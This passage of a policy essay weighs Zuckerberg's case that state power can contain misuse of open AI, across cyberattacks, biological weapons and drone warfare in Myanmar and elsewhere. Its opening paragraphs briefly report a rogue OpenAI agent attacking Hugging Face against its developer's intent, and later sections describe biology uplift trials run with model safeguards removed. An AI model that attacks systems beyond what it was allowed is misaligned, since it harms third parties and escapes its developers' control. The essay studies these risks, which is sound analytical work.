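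Developers could also solve the problem by checking who is asking. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access program after the attack. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst quoted in CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, wanted American laboratories to replace blanket refusals with this kind of controlled access. This works for a company that has OpenAI's attention, but a school district that discovers an intruder in its network on a Saturday night may have to wait for approval. It can download an open model immediately if it has the hardware and expertise to run it.

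The attacker in this case was an AI whose developer hadn't meant it to attack anyone, so the incident is weak evidence about whether the police can keep bad actors in check. Platformer drew the opposite conclusion to Zuckerberg's, arguing that if companies can't reliably contain such systems in their own tests, giving more people access sooner is a mistake.

### What police and armies contribute

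Little of the work described so far involves police or soldiers. Private companies and volunteers find most of the flaws, write the patches and install them. Governments can order their own offices to install patches. The US cybersecurity agency, for example, gave federal agencies until 16 October to patch the Windows flaw that attackers were already using, but that deadline didn't apply to hospitals or private businesses.

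Governments can also make defense harder by hiding software flaws. The NSA knew for years about a flaw in Windows and kept it secret. Microsoft released a patch about a month before hackers leaked the agency's method of exploiting the flaw. A month after the leak, the WannaCry attack used the flaw to lock hundreds of thousands of computers whose owners hadn't installed the patch, causing more than $4 billion in losses. Marcus Hutchins, a private security researcher, did much to limit the damage.

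Police can find the attackers, arrest them and seize their servers. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that the threat of prison deters more attacks than a purely economic calculation would predict. Investigators trace hackers through the code they reuse, their working hours and other habits. Hackers are sometimes arrested abroad, as when police in Italy arrested an alleged Chinese hacker at the request of the United States. Governments also sometimes restrain hackers on their own territory to avoid trouble with other countries.

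AI may weaken this deterrent because it can write new code for each attack and work around the clock, leaving fewer traces of the attacker's personal habits. Better monitoring will also help investigators, but *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* expects attackers to gain more in the short term. A state's lead in computing power would help investigators if AI can find patterns that people miss in intercepted messages and payments.

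The record against cybercrime from before the current AI models is mixed. Ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, took about $814 million in 2024, 35% less than in 2023, according to the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis. In February 2024, police from several countries seized servers belonging to LockBit, then one of the largest gangs, and arrested two suspects in Poland and Ukraine. But LockBit had a new site running within a week, and the man American prosecutors later named as its leader was in Russia. The losses that victims of all internet crime reported to the FBI rose by a third in 2024, to $16.6 billion, mostly because of fraud.

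The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance shows how little arrests can do when the attacker is another state. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from it, nearly eight times what ransomware gangs took in 2024. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. The thieves had prepared for months, according to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation. They held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool belonged to Binance and that the other steps needed no AI. Companies that adopt AI also give attackers something new to break into. VulnCheck counted 28 flaws in AI products among those exploited in the first half of 2026.

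The FBI could name the culprit within weeks, but North Korea doesn't hand over its hackers. The United States charged one of them over WannaCry in 2018 and never got him into court. The American military is far stronger than North Korea's by any measure on Zuckerberg's list. But it can't use most of that strength to respond to cryptocurrency theft, because a conflict with a nuclear-armed state could cost far more than $6.3 billion. Sanctions already cut North Korea off from most legal trade, which leaves little for new ones to block.

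## Biological attack

A government may not know for weeks that a biological attack has taken place. If the disease is contagious, it keeps spreading without any more effort from the attacker. He doesn't have to break through a defended line or hold territory, so better weapons and larger forces are little help against him. A government can still deter him, detect his preparations, keep materials from him, spot the outbreak and treat the sick, but police and armies are useful for only some of these tasks.

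### Why threats fail

Deterrence works on people who expect to pay for what they do. In a simple model, a would-be attacker holds back if

p × C > B

where p is his chance of getting caught, C is how much he minds the punishment, and B is how much he wants to carry out the attack. A stronger army can threaten worse retaliation, which raises C for most people. But someone who expects to die in the attack has little left to lose, so C stays near zero. For someone who expects to remain unidentified, p is near zero, and a harsher punishment makes little difference.

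An attacker can realistically hope to remain unidentified. In 2001 somebody mailed letters containing anthrax that killed five people in the United States. The FBI took almost seven years to settle on Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefense laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him. Methods of tracing an attack have improved, but the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense concludes, in an article excerpted in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, that the country is still not fully ready to determine who is responsible for the next one.

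Threats work better against governments, which have territory and leaders to lose, and against groups that hope to survive. Zuckerberg's comparison of weapons applies to these opponents if investigators can identify them.

### Detecting a plot

Police strength helps most before the attack. Informants, wiretaps and search warrants have stopped many terrorist plots, especially those that involved several people. Informants can learn less about a lone attacker, and much of what he does may look like ordinary research.

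Suppose a country has a million people with training in biology, and ten of them are planning an attack. A program that flags 99% of plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would give the police a list of about 10,000 people, about ten of them plotters. A government with plenty of computing power could have AI check most of these leads, which gives some support to Zuckerberg's premise about computing. But the last check may require a warrant and a visit, and the program can't flag someone who leaves no trace in its data.

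According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*, the United States has intercepted dangerous material more by luck than by design. Border agents can seize a suspicious sample but have no standard procedure for identifying it, and unlicensed laboratories have operated until someone found them by accident.

The developers of closed models can look for warning signs in what people ask. In September 2026, WDBO reported that Anthropic had found unnamed users trying to get Claude's help with research that could have led to biological weapons. But this monitoring can fail. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a misapplied setting switched off Anthropic's biological weapons filters for about 50,000 contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting also switched off the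 logs of what the filters would have caught. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse.

### Controlling materials

Zuckerberg puts much of his hope in controlling materials. Meta's essay argues that governments can regulate physical components more easily than the spread of knowledge. He is probably right, because much of the knowledge is already public. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found a high potential for misuse in 23% of the best-performing AI tools for biology. More than 60% of those were fully open source.

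Materials usually pass through a company that can refuse to sell them. Companies that make synthetic DNA, for example, can check both the order and the customer. Gammack, who works in the industry, argues in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that voluntary screening isn't enough, because a company that skips it may win the order. He wants Congress to require screening. A bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would do so, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. A June 2026 open letter in GEN, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, drew support from scientists, technologists and former White House officials.

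Screening also has to keep up with AI, which can design sequences that don't resemble any known threat. On 13 October the US standard changed to cover sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, whether or not they resemble a listed threat. Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that eleven days before the change, the government still hadn't published the guidance it had promised on how to apply the standard.

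Zuckerberg's argument about materials therefore supports building these controls but doesn't yet justify relying on them. These controls depend on legal authority, inspectors and cooperation between countries, and hardly at all on weapons.

### After the release

Early detection is valuable because epidemics grow exponentially. If cases double every three days, a health agency that recognizes an outbreak nine days sooner has an eighth as many cases to deal with. Doctors and laboratories do most of the detection, and they may not realize that an outbreak is deliberate. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon deliberately gave 751 people food poisoning. Health officials blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers and learned of the attack only a year later, when the commune's leader accused some of his followers.

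Armies can help with treatment, though with trucks and planners rather than missiles. During the Covid-19 pandemic, an American general ran the logistics of distributing vaccines. Distribution began about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Zuckerberg wants regulators to approve new treatments faster, and a government's computing power could help scientists design them. Bengio and colleagues add other measures, such as reducing the spread of disease indoors and developing antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. These measures protect people even if nobody finds the attacker.

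Governments differ in how much they invest in the defenses that matter most against a pandemic, and even a country with the world's strongest army can neglect them. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has cut some biodefense funding and left key federal posts empty.

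### How much AI helps a novice

If AI barely helps people without training, these weaknesses matter less. The largest laboratory trial found no significant benefit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with little or no laboratory experience who spent eight weeks, without human guidance, on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. A randomly chosen 77 could use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

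So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this one would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

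The forecasts had been much higher, at 27% completion with AI and 12% without it. Parry, Williams and colleagues report them in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, which surveyed 30 people with excellent forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

One explanation is that people learn laboratory skills by watching and practicing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. Another explanation is that the models often gave incorrect advice, as researchers at SecureBio and RAND found when they read the participants' conversations, according to the same Homeland Security Newswire digest. The result would hold longer if the first explanation matters more, because better models can correct bad advice but novices would still need to practice. The models in the trial are now more than a year old, so the trial provides little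 evidence about the best current ones.

AI helps far more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 biology novices, 47 of whom had a background in science or engineering, on eight sets of questions and computer tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports. On one virology troubleshooting test, novices with AI scored 28%, while experts had averaged 22%. The latest models working alone scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The novices apparently failed to use much of the models' capabilities, so models that direct more of the work themselves could help them more.

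Companies have also run small trials in which novices write plans. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Bengio and colleagues describe the help from Claude, with its safeguards removed, as substantial. A more recent trial, in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), compared the company's new model, Beam, with Kimi K3, using about ten novices for each. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero.

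Reflection asked whether releasing Beam would add to the danger from models already available. That question is sensible for one release but a poor guide to a long series of them. If each new open-weight model helps an attacker 10% more than the last, no single release looks alarming, but after eight releases the help has more than doubled.

Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help with known biological or chemical weapons to people with basic technical training, according to MCNAIR, which reviewed the company's tests. In August 2026, Anthropic still rated the risk from such weapons as low, though it had raised the rating from "very low" in February after discovering the gap in its filters. The rating takes account of Anthropic's safeguards, so it would not apply to an equally capable open-weight model, whose safeguards anyone could remove.

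Bengio and colleagues report that AI matches or exceeds experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. But they call its effect on the actual risk substantially uncertain, because making a weapon takes more than knowledge and because studies of how much AI helps are hard to carry out.

### Many steps, or a few

*AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* (Olvera) gives a reason to doubt that moderate help from AI would change much. If an attack takes seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the attack succeeds less than 1% of the time. An AI that made one step certain would only double that chance.

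The calculation assumes that the attacker gets one try at each step. If he gets three independent tries and can tell when he has failed, his chance of success rises to 87.5% per step and 39% for all seven. Real failures are often not independent, since someone who doesn't understand his mistake will repeat it. An AI that explains the mistake could therefore help much more than one that only supplies a plan. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also think that experts overrate hands-on experience as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb.

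### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what would follow if these barriers disappeared. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have made them at home. A few people in any large population would want to use them, and no threat would deter them all.

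He hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In this condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve its most serious coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population.

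Bostrom argued that if a small group could cause such destruction, a state would need preventive policing good enough to stop practically every attempt. Countries would also need global governance, because one that failed to police its people could endanger all the others. To show what such policing might involve, he described a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI analyzes the recordings, and officers intervene when something looks suspicious.

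The fully private mode Zuckerberg wants for personal AI would hide the preparations that police would have to find in Bostrom's scenario. If Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is true and biology is a "black ball", a technology that destroys civilization by default, wide access to AI would be safe only under surveillance that Zuckerberg would reject.

But the hypothesis is conditional, and nobody has shown that such a technology exists. Better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and faster detection could keep biology from becoming such a technology. The surveillance would have to be almost perfect. If a thousand people attempt an attack and the police stop 99% of them, ten still get through, so society has given up its privacy without becoming safe.

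The most serious objection to surveillance is that the state running it may itself be a threat. Bostrom accepts that these powers could help a tyrant take and keep control. Governments have also built the largest biological weapons programs. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning these weapons and then secretly expanded its program. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A surveillance system run by that government would have protected the program from exposure.

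*Who Should We Fear More* (Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson, 2020) compares biohackers, disgruntled scientists and bad governments as possible culprits. In its model, an attacker has to complete a chain of steps, and more powerful actors are more likely to complete each one. Weak actors are far more numerous, but if the chain is long, almost all of them fail at some step, so the culprit is probably a powerful actor.

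As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose that 10,000 lone attackers each have a 20% chance of completing any given step, and ten hostile governments each have a 90% chance.

| Number of steps | Expected successes by lone attackers | Expected successes by governments |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 6.6 |

If an attack takes ten steps, lone attackers hardly matter, but if it takes four, they are the larger danger. Sandberg and Nelson's result is therefore an objection to Bostrom only while attacks require many steps, and AI could reduce that number. Their model also supports controls on materials, because the hardest step does the most to limit weak actors. A government that keeps that step hard for everyone may not need mass surveillance.

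Insiders fall between these groups. Ivins had training, equipment and permission to work with anthrax, so more soldiers at the gate would not have stopped him.

### Whether small attacks would give warning

Zuckerberg points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused a significant problem. He suggests that this may be because they have no financial motive. He admits that there are few precedents to judge by, and says that society should adjust its strategy if harmful examples emerge.

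How reassuring this record is depends on why attacks have been rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes the biosecurity researcher David Manheim, who says that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and adds that those who do rarely have the necessary expertise. AI changes little if attacks have been rare mainly because few people want to carry them out, but if the main reason is that few people know how, the record is a poor guide to future risk, because AI supplies that expertise.

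Scott Alexander argues, partly from this record, that small attacks would come before large ones. He notes in Astral Codex Ten that the median death toll of the non-state biological attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero, and that most of the classic agents don't scale up to mass killing. An AI that doubled an attacker's effectiveness might raise the toll of an anthrax mailing from one death to two, which he thinks would provoke a crackdown. He responds to the worry that attacks are too rare to give this warning by saying that AI would probably make them more frequent as well as deadlier, and that AI-assisted hacking would alarm governments anyway.

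This is plausible for poisons and for diseases that don't pass from person to person, because the harm depends roughly on how much the attacker releases. With a contagious disease, the harm also depends on R, the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is below 1, a single case leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) cases in total, counting the first, which is two cases when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the outbreak can keep growing until immunity, treatment or changes in behavior stop it. An attacker's results could therefore go from a handful of cases to an epidemic, without a mid-sized outbreak to warn anyone.

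Governments can also miss the warnings they get. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, attempted several biological attacks in the early 1990s, which failed so completely that the authorities didn't recognize them. In June 1994 it released nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people. Police first suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims, and they still hadn't stopped the cult when it attacked the Tokyo subway nine months later and killed more than a dozen people.

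Alexander is right that governments react strongly once they recognize an attack. After the anthrax letters, the United States spent billions of dollars on biodefense. But some of that money gave more laboratories access to dangerous pathogens, so more people had the kind of access Ivins had. The government's attention also faded, as the recent cuts suggest.

Casey Newton argues in Platformer that Zuckerberg has no answer to harms "we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. Adjusting after the first harmful examples is reasonable for attacks that kill a few people and then stop, but not for a contagious disease, because the first attack could kill millions. By then a government could no longer recall an open-weight model that had helped the attacker, and a vaccine might still be most of a year away.

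## Weapons, from rifles to autonomous drones

Zuckerberg's first premise is that police and armies have more weapons than the people who would misuse AI. George Orwell thought the price of weapons mattered more than their number. In *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945), he argued that, with some exceptions, an age tends toward despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, but "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple.

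Orwell classed tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. Craftsmen almost anywhere could make a musket, and he thought this had made the American and French revolutions possible. Rifles were more complicated, but they were cheap and easy to smuggle, so even poor nations could fight for their independence. He believed every later invention had favored the state, and that the atomic bomb would too, because only three or four countries could afford to build one.

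He added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it", a condition that matters a great deal for drones.

### Guns came long before democracy

The timing doesn't fit Orwell's rule well. A commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* (2026), an essay on the military basis of democracy, pointed out that longbows, pikes and guns were challenging armored horsemen by about 1200 and had clearly overtaken them by 1500. Most of Europe stayed undemocratic for another three or four centuries. Gunpowder even helped some kings, who could afford the cannon that broke down noblemen's castle walls.

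Another reader of the essay proposed instead that ordinary people gain power when rulers need a large class of trained fighters who can organize and make demands. In ancient Athens, for example, the heavy infantry were also voters. A third reader added the example of the Athenian navy's rowers, who were mostly middle- or lower-class men. By contrast, in societies that relied on chariots, a small elite could keep power because few people could afford a chariot.

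This explains 1500 better, since a king could hire mercenaries or drill peasants who had little claim on him afterward. It also fits Sweden, which introduced conscription in 1901. Campaigners demanded "one man, one vote, one rifle", and most men had won the vote for the lower house by 1909. But Prussia conscripted men from 1814, and until 1918 its voting system gave the rich far more weight than the poor. Being needed as soldiers gives people bargaining power, but it doesn't always win them an equal vote.

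The two rules lead to different forecasts for AI. Under Orwell's, cheap drones should help ordinary people. Under the other, drones help ordinary people only if it takes many skilled people to fly them. A government that can run 10,000 drones with a few hundred engineers has to please only those engineers.

### The American argument about private guns

Americans can buy guns almost anywhere, as LeCun pointed out when he defended open models. By a simple count, Zuckerberg's premise is false for guns in the United States. The Small Arms Survey, a research group in Geneva, estimated that American civilians owned about 393 million guns in 2017, while the armed forces had about 4.5 million and the police about one million. The state leads in aircraft, armored vehicles and organization.

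Some Americans believe that widespread gun ownership deters tyranny. James Madison made an early version of this argument in *Federalist* No. 46 in 1788, estimating that a federal army could have at most 25,000 or 30,000 men and would face nearly half a million armed citizens. A small modern example comes from Athens, Tennessee, where sheriff's deputies took ballot boxes to the county jail in 1946. Returning war veterans besieged the jail until the deputies surrendered, and the veterans' candidates took office. But the veterans faced only one county's deputies, and they got many of their rifles from a National Guard armory.

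People with private guns have also overthrown lawful governments. In 1898 armed white men in Wilmington, North Carolina, killed Black residents and forced out the elected city government. Many Iraqi households owned guns under Saddam Hussein, yet he ruled for 24 years until a foreign invasion removed him. Britain and Japan have stayed democratic with very few private guns.

None of this settles whether armed citizens deter a government, because deterrence leaves little evidence. If a president gives up the idea of a coup because too many citizens are armed, historians may never learn of it. The cases do suggest that organization matters at least as much as owning weapons. Madison assumed that state governments would lead his half a million citizens. AI may differ from a rifle because it could help people plan and coordinate, though it could also help groups like the men who seized Wilmington.

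### What kind of weapon AI is

Orwell asked how difficult the atomic bomb was to manufacture. For AI, the answer depends on whether someone is training a model or copying one. Training a frontier model takes a data center that, like a battleship, very few organizations can afford. Copying a finished open-weight model costs almost nothing, less than any rifle. But a model can't physically hurt anyone unless somebody connects it to a machine, which needs motors, batteries and perhaps explosives.

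In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a missile. His example was the Reaper, a large American drone that a pilot flies remotely. A Reaper flown by an algorithm would look the same from the outside. The algorithm could spread easily once it existed, but the aircraft would still be too expensive for most buyers.

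In his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, which Albert Chavez summarizes in a review, Horowitz argues that which organizations adopt a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much they must change the way they work. Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and reorganization. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed, and most navies have preferred to buy submarines and missiles that threaten carriers. Nuclear weapons take a great deal of money but less reorganization. Suicide bombing is cheap, but the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted it, because they had long experience with other methods and it would have meant sacrificing trained members. Al-Qaeda, which did adopt it, had fewer established habits to give up.

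If the theory is right, cheap and organizationally simple innovations should reach weak groups quickly, while costly and complex ones should stay with a few rich states. Small commercial drones are cheap and simple. A few people can learn to fly one from online videos, and a rebel group has no fighter pilots who might resent it, as an established air force does. Horowitz noted that the US Air Force had been hesitant about uncrewed aircraft. A drone swarm that works with satellites and early-warning planes is costly and complex. AI could make some innovations of this sort cheap and simple enough for weak groups by doing planning and coordination that used to require a trained staff.

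*The Diffusion of Drone Warfare* (Gilli and Gilli, 2016) argued that fears about the spread of drones were exaggerated, and found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt combat drones. The study covered purpose-built military systems, not farm drones like those that changed the war in Myanmar.

### How Myanmar's army caught up

Myanmar's civil war is a good test because the rebels were ahead in drones for more than two years. The army seized power in February 2021 and killed more than 500 people while crushing the protests that followed. *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* (Arnold, 2026) puts the army's strength at 350,000, with jets and artillery its opponents could not match. Some of the new fighters started with slingshots and flintlock rifles, according to *2 years after coup, drones turning the tide for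 Myanmar's armed resistance*.

Others made guns on 3D printers. Jamestown Foundation's *Anti-Junta Rebels Resort to 3D-Printed Weapons in Myanmar* explains that these were mostly a stopgap. Fighters used them for training and for raids meant to capture factory-made guns.

Drones made a larger difference. The conflict monitor ACLED dates the first reported rebel drone attack to December 2021, and by mid-2025 it had recorded more than 2,100 rebel drone strikes in over 600 places (*The war from the sky*, 2025). The most useful model was a Chinese crop-spraying drone that could carry mortar rounds. Three ethnic armies bought it in bulk and probably dropped more than 20,000 bombs in Operation 1027, an offensive they began in late 2023. They also had captured artillery and decades of experience, and Myanmar's army was already worn down. The BBC estimated that by late 2024 the army had stable control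 of only 21% of the country.

The army then copied the rebels. In mid-2024 it bought 2,000 to 3,000 farm drones from China, and in July it set up a drone directorate with Chinese and Russian help. It also installed jammers, which cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, at almost all its major bases. The newer jammers block four frequency channels at up to 1,000 meters, and most rebel drones have only three.

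The army also tried to limit the rebels' supply of drones. At its request, China restricted exports of drones and parts, which helped push the price of a farm drone from $3,000 to $6,250. Su Mon Thant, who wrote ACLED's report, said in DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* that the army can order a thousand drones at once, while the rebels spend three months trying to get two. The army has this advantage partly because it has more money and partly because other governments deal with it as a state.

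It's hard to say how much of the army's recovery came from drones and jamming. Associated Press' *Myanmar military recaptures 2 strategic border towns from ethnic militias* (2026) credits conscription and ceasefires that China arranged. Ordinary airstrikes remained the army's most frequent tactic in 2025, though drones increasingly guided them, according to The Star's *Junta regains ground with drones, ‘human waves’* (2025). ACLED counted 1,134 airstrikes from January to May 2025, compared with 197 in the same months of 2023. Arnold gives drones a large role, but in attacks that also used artillery, aircraft and some 70,000 new conscripts.

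Myanmar's army has also regained less than headlines suggest. ISP-Myanmar's *MAF’s Offensives Expand into FDI Territories* (2026) counts 101 towns lost since the coup and 22 retaken by the end of June 2026, three of them through Chinese mediation. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *The Junta’s Campaign to Recapture Resistance-Controlled Towns* counts 17 of 104 retaken by mid-May, and ACLED's *Myanmar outlook* (2026) counts about 27 retaken by July. By ISP-Myanmar's figures, the army regained more than a fifth of the towns but only 9% of the lost land, because it concentrated on towns and roads it needs for supplies and trade. ISP-Myanmar's *Resistance Forces’ Control Areas Expanded After Operation 1027* (2026) puts the share of the country still outside the army's control in late May at about 39%.

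Myanmar's army is still advancing. In November it took a resistance headquarters and ten other bases in the south, according to state media reports cited in Business Standard's *Myanmar military captures key resistance headquarters, 10 opposition bases*. But ACLED thinks a decisive victory is unlikely, because the rebels have returned to guerrilla warfare and many young people have left the country to avoid the draft.

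The rebels have adapted too. In September six small drones attacked an air base that shares a runway with Mandalay's airport. State media said the army had intercepted all six, but the airport was still closed two days later, according to AGC Communication News' *MYANMAR. La Giunta perde la superiorità aerea*. Burma News International's *Arakan Army Uses Electronic Warfare to Neutralize Junta Drones in Magway Region* reports that one of the strongest rebel armies now brings down the military's drones electronically. Rebels also use drones that cost a few hundred dollars to hit supply helicopters as they land. These attacks endanger isolated outposts but don't stop the jets, according to the Midgard OSINT Review's *Myanmar’s resistance is hunting junta helicopters at the landing zone* (2026).

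Orwell's condition describes this war well. The cheap weapon worked until the army had an answer, which took about two and a half years from the first rebel drone attack. Zuckerberg could fairly say that the side with more resources caught up, but the army had lost most of those 101 towns by then and has not regained most of them. It also needed a much stronger state to sell it the equipment and close the border to the rebels.

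AI could make jamming less effective. Jamming works by cutting the contact between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that can recognize its target doesn't need that contact in the last part of its flight. *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State*, in The New Atlantis, describes how Ukraine attacked bombers deep inside Russia in June 2025 with drones trained on photographs of an old bomber in a museum, although human pilots still took over for part of the flight. If rebels could download such software, the army would need nets, guns or interceptor drones instead of jammers. But rebels might not adopt it quickly. Drones controlled through a fiber-optic cable are also immune to jamming and were common in Ukraine by late 2024, yet Arnold found no similar shift to them in Myanmar even in 2025.

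### The price of shooting down a drone

Rich states also struggle against cheap drones, mainly because they are expensive to stop. Horowitz and Kahn, in *First Ukraine, Now Iran* (2026), call cheap, accurate weapons in large numbers "precise mass." Iran's Shahed-136 drone costs $20,000 to $50,000 and can fly up to 2,000 kilometers. An advanced Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, and even the cheaper Coyote costs $125,000. By 2 March 2026, days into the American and Israeli war with Iran, the United Arab Emirates had reported 689 drones and 182 missiles aimed at it. Lockheed made only about 600 Patriot interceptors in all of 2025.

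Defenders in Ukraine often shoot down up to 80% of such drones. At that rate, an attacker who pays $35,000 per drone spends $175,000 for each one that gets through. A defender who fired one $4 million Patriot missile at each of the other four would spend $16 million. Defenders use cheaper weapons where they can, and saving an oil terminal is worth $4 million. Running out of interceptors is a greater danger than the cost.

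Iran is a state, so its attacks don't show what a private group could do. The Houthis are a closer example. They have attacked ships in the Red Sea with Iranian drones and their own copies. The attacks cost shipping companies and the US Navy billions of dollars, according to War on the Rocks. But the Houthis control much of Yemen, and a government supplies them. A criminal gang could buy a dozen drones in a shop, but it would have trouble building and storing hundreds of Shaheds without the police noticing.

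### Drones over a city

A dozen drones are enough to cause a disaster at a football stadium. *Moving Targets* (2025), an article on drone terrorism, warns that consumer drones allow precise attacks and bypass traditional defenses. Such attacks have been rare so far, but that is only mildly reassuring. *On the Horizon*, a study of the same threat, finds that terrorists' use of drones stays much the same for long periods and then changes rapidly.

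Police can't use most of an army's drone defenses over a crowd, because a drone they stop could fall on people. In November 2023 the Myanmar army jammed a rebel drone carrying a bomb, and the drone crashed into a monastery, destroying the building and injuring a novice monk. In March 2026 debris from an intercepted drone started a fire in the oil zone at Fujairah, in the United Arab Emirates. Jammers can also disrupt other radio signals, including those of the emergency services.

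Coverage is also a problem. A jammer with a range of one kilometer covers about three square kilometers, so New York City would need roughly 250 of them even if their coverage never overlapped. Police therefore protect particular events and buildings, and an attacker can choose an unprotected one. Officers also have little time to decide whether a drone belongs to an attacker or a photographer, because a drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour crosses the jammer's one-kilometer range in 36 seconds.

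Lawmakers have been slow to give police the power to stop drones. Until December 2025, only a few federal agencies in the United States could legally jam or bring down a drone. Congress then extended that power to state and local officers who complete federal training. Finding the pilot is often harder than stopping the drone. In December 2018, reported drone sightings closed London's Gatwick Airport for much of two days and disrupted about 1,000 flights. Police never found anyone responsible, and some people doubted that there had been a drone. Many detectors work by picking up the radio link between pilot and drone, so a drone that flies itself would be harder to notice and much harder to trace.

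The first premise is therefore weakest in cities, where most people would want police protection. A city's police force may have far more weapons than an attacker with three drones, but it can safely fire few of them.

### Whether armed control still needs consent

*A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State*, an essay in The New Atlantis, argues that cheap AI drones will weaken states' control over their territory. A government could once assume that bases and power stations deep inside the country were safe. If small groups can strike them from anywhere, fragile states may survive only in name, while warlords or companies provide what security there is. The essay predicts that strong states will survive by watching their citizens much more closely, and accepts "police state" as a description of the result.

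Its main examples are Ukraine's attack on the Russian bombers and Israel's use of drones launched from inside Iran. These show that cheap drones can get past a large country's defenses. They are weak evidence that small groups can do the same, since both attackers were states with excellent intelligence services, and Ukraine spent about a year and a half preparing. Myanmar's rebels are better evidence, because they have used drones to attack air bases and the army's headquarters in the capital, though Arnold judges that such attacks were never frequent enough to ground the military's jets.

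*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* warns that smart weapons could make rulers too secure. Modern wars between great powers have been so expensive that only governments with broad support could pay for them. Mass-produced smart weapons might end that dependence, because a government with automated factories needs fewer taxpayers and soldiers. Its machines also wouldn't refuse an order. Horowitz wrote in 2018 that this appeals to autocracies, which don't trust their people and would like to rely on fewer of them to fight.

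Both essays could be right. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* itself suggests that governments may find mass protests easy to ignore while lone hackers and saboteurs can still disrupt large systems. That would be the worst combination for Zuckerberg's argument, in which wide access is supposed to leave the state stronger than any small group but weaker than a large share of its citizens acting together.

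Several readers of the essay doubted that machines can replace consent. One argued that the hard part of any occupation is persuading people that the government is legitimate, and that robots are no better at this than riflemen. A modern economy produces little for a ruler whose people won't cooperate, and insurgents can keep him from using most of what it does produce. The same reader guessed that governments lose between 5% and 20% of such conflicts, which would make shooting protesters a serious risk.

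Another reader replied that a ruler who lives off mines and automated factories needs only guards, not the population's cooperation. The first reader answered that no practical number of robots could protect a mine from a truly hostile population, unless the ruler was prepared to kill or expel everyone nearby.

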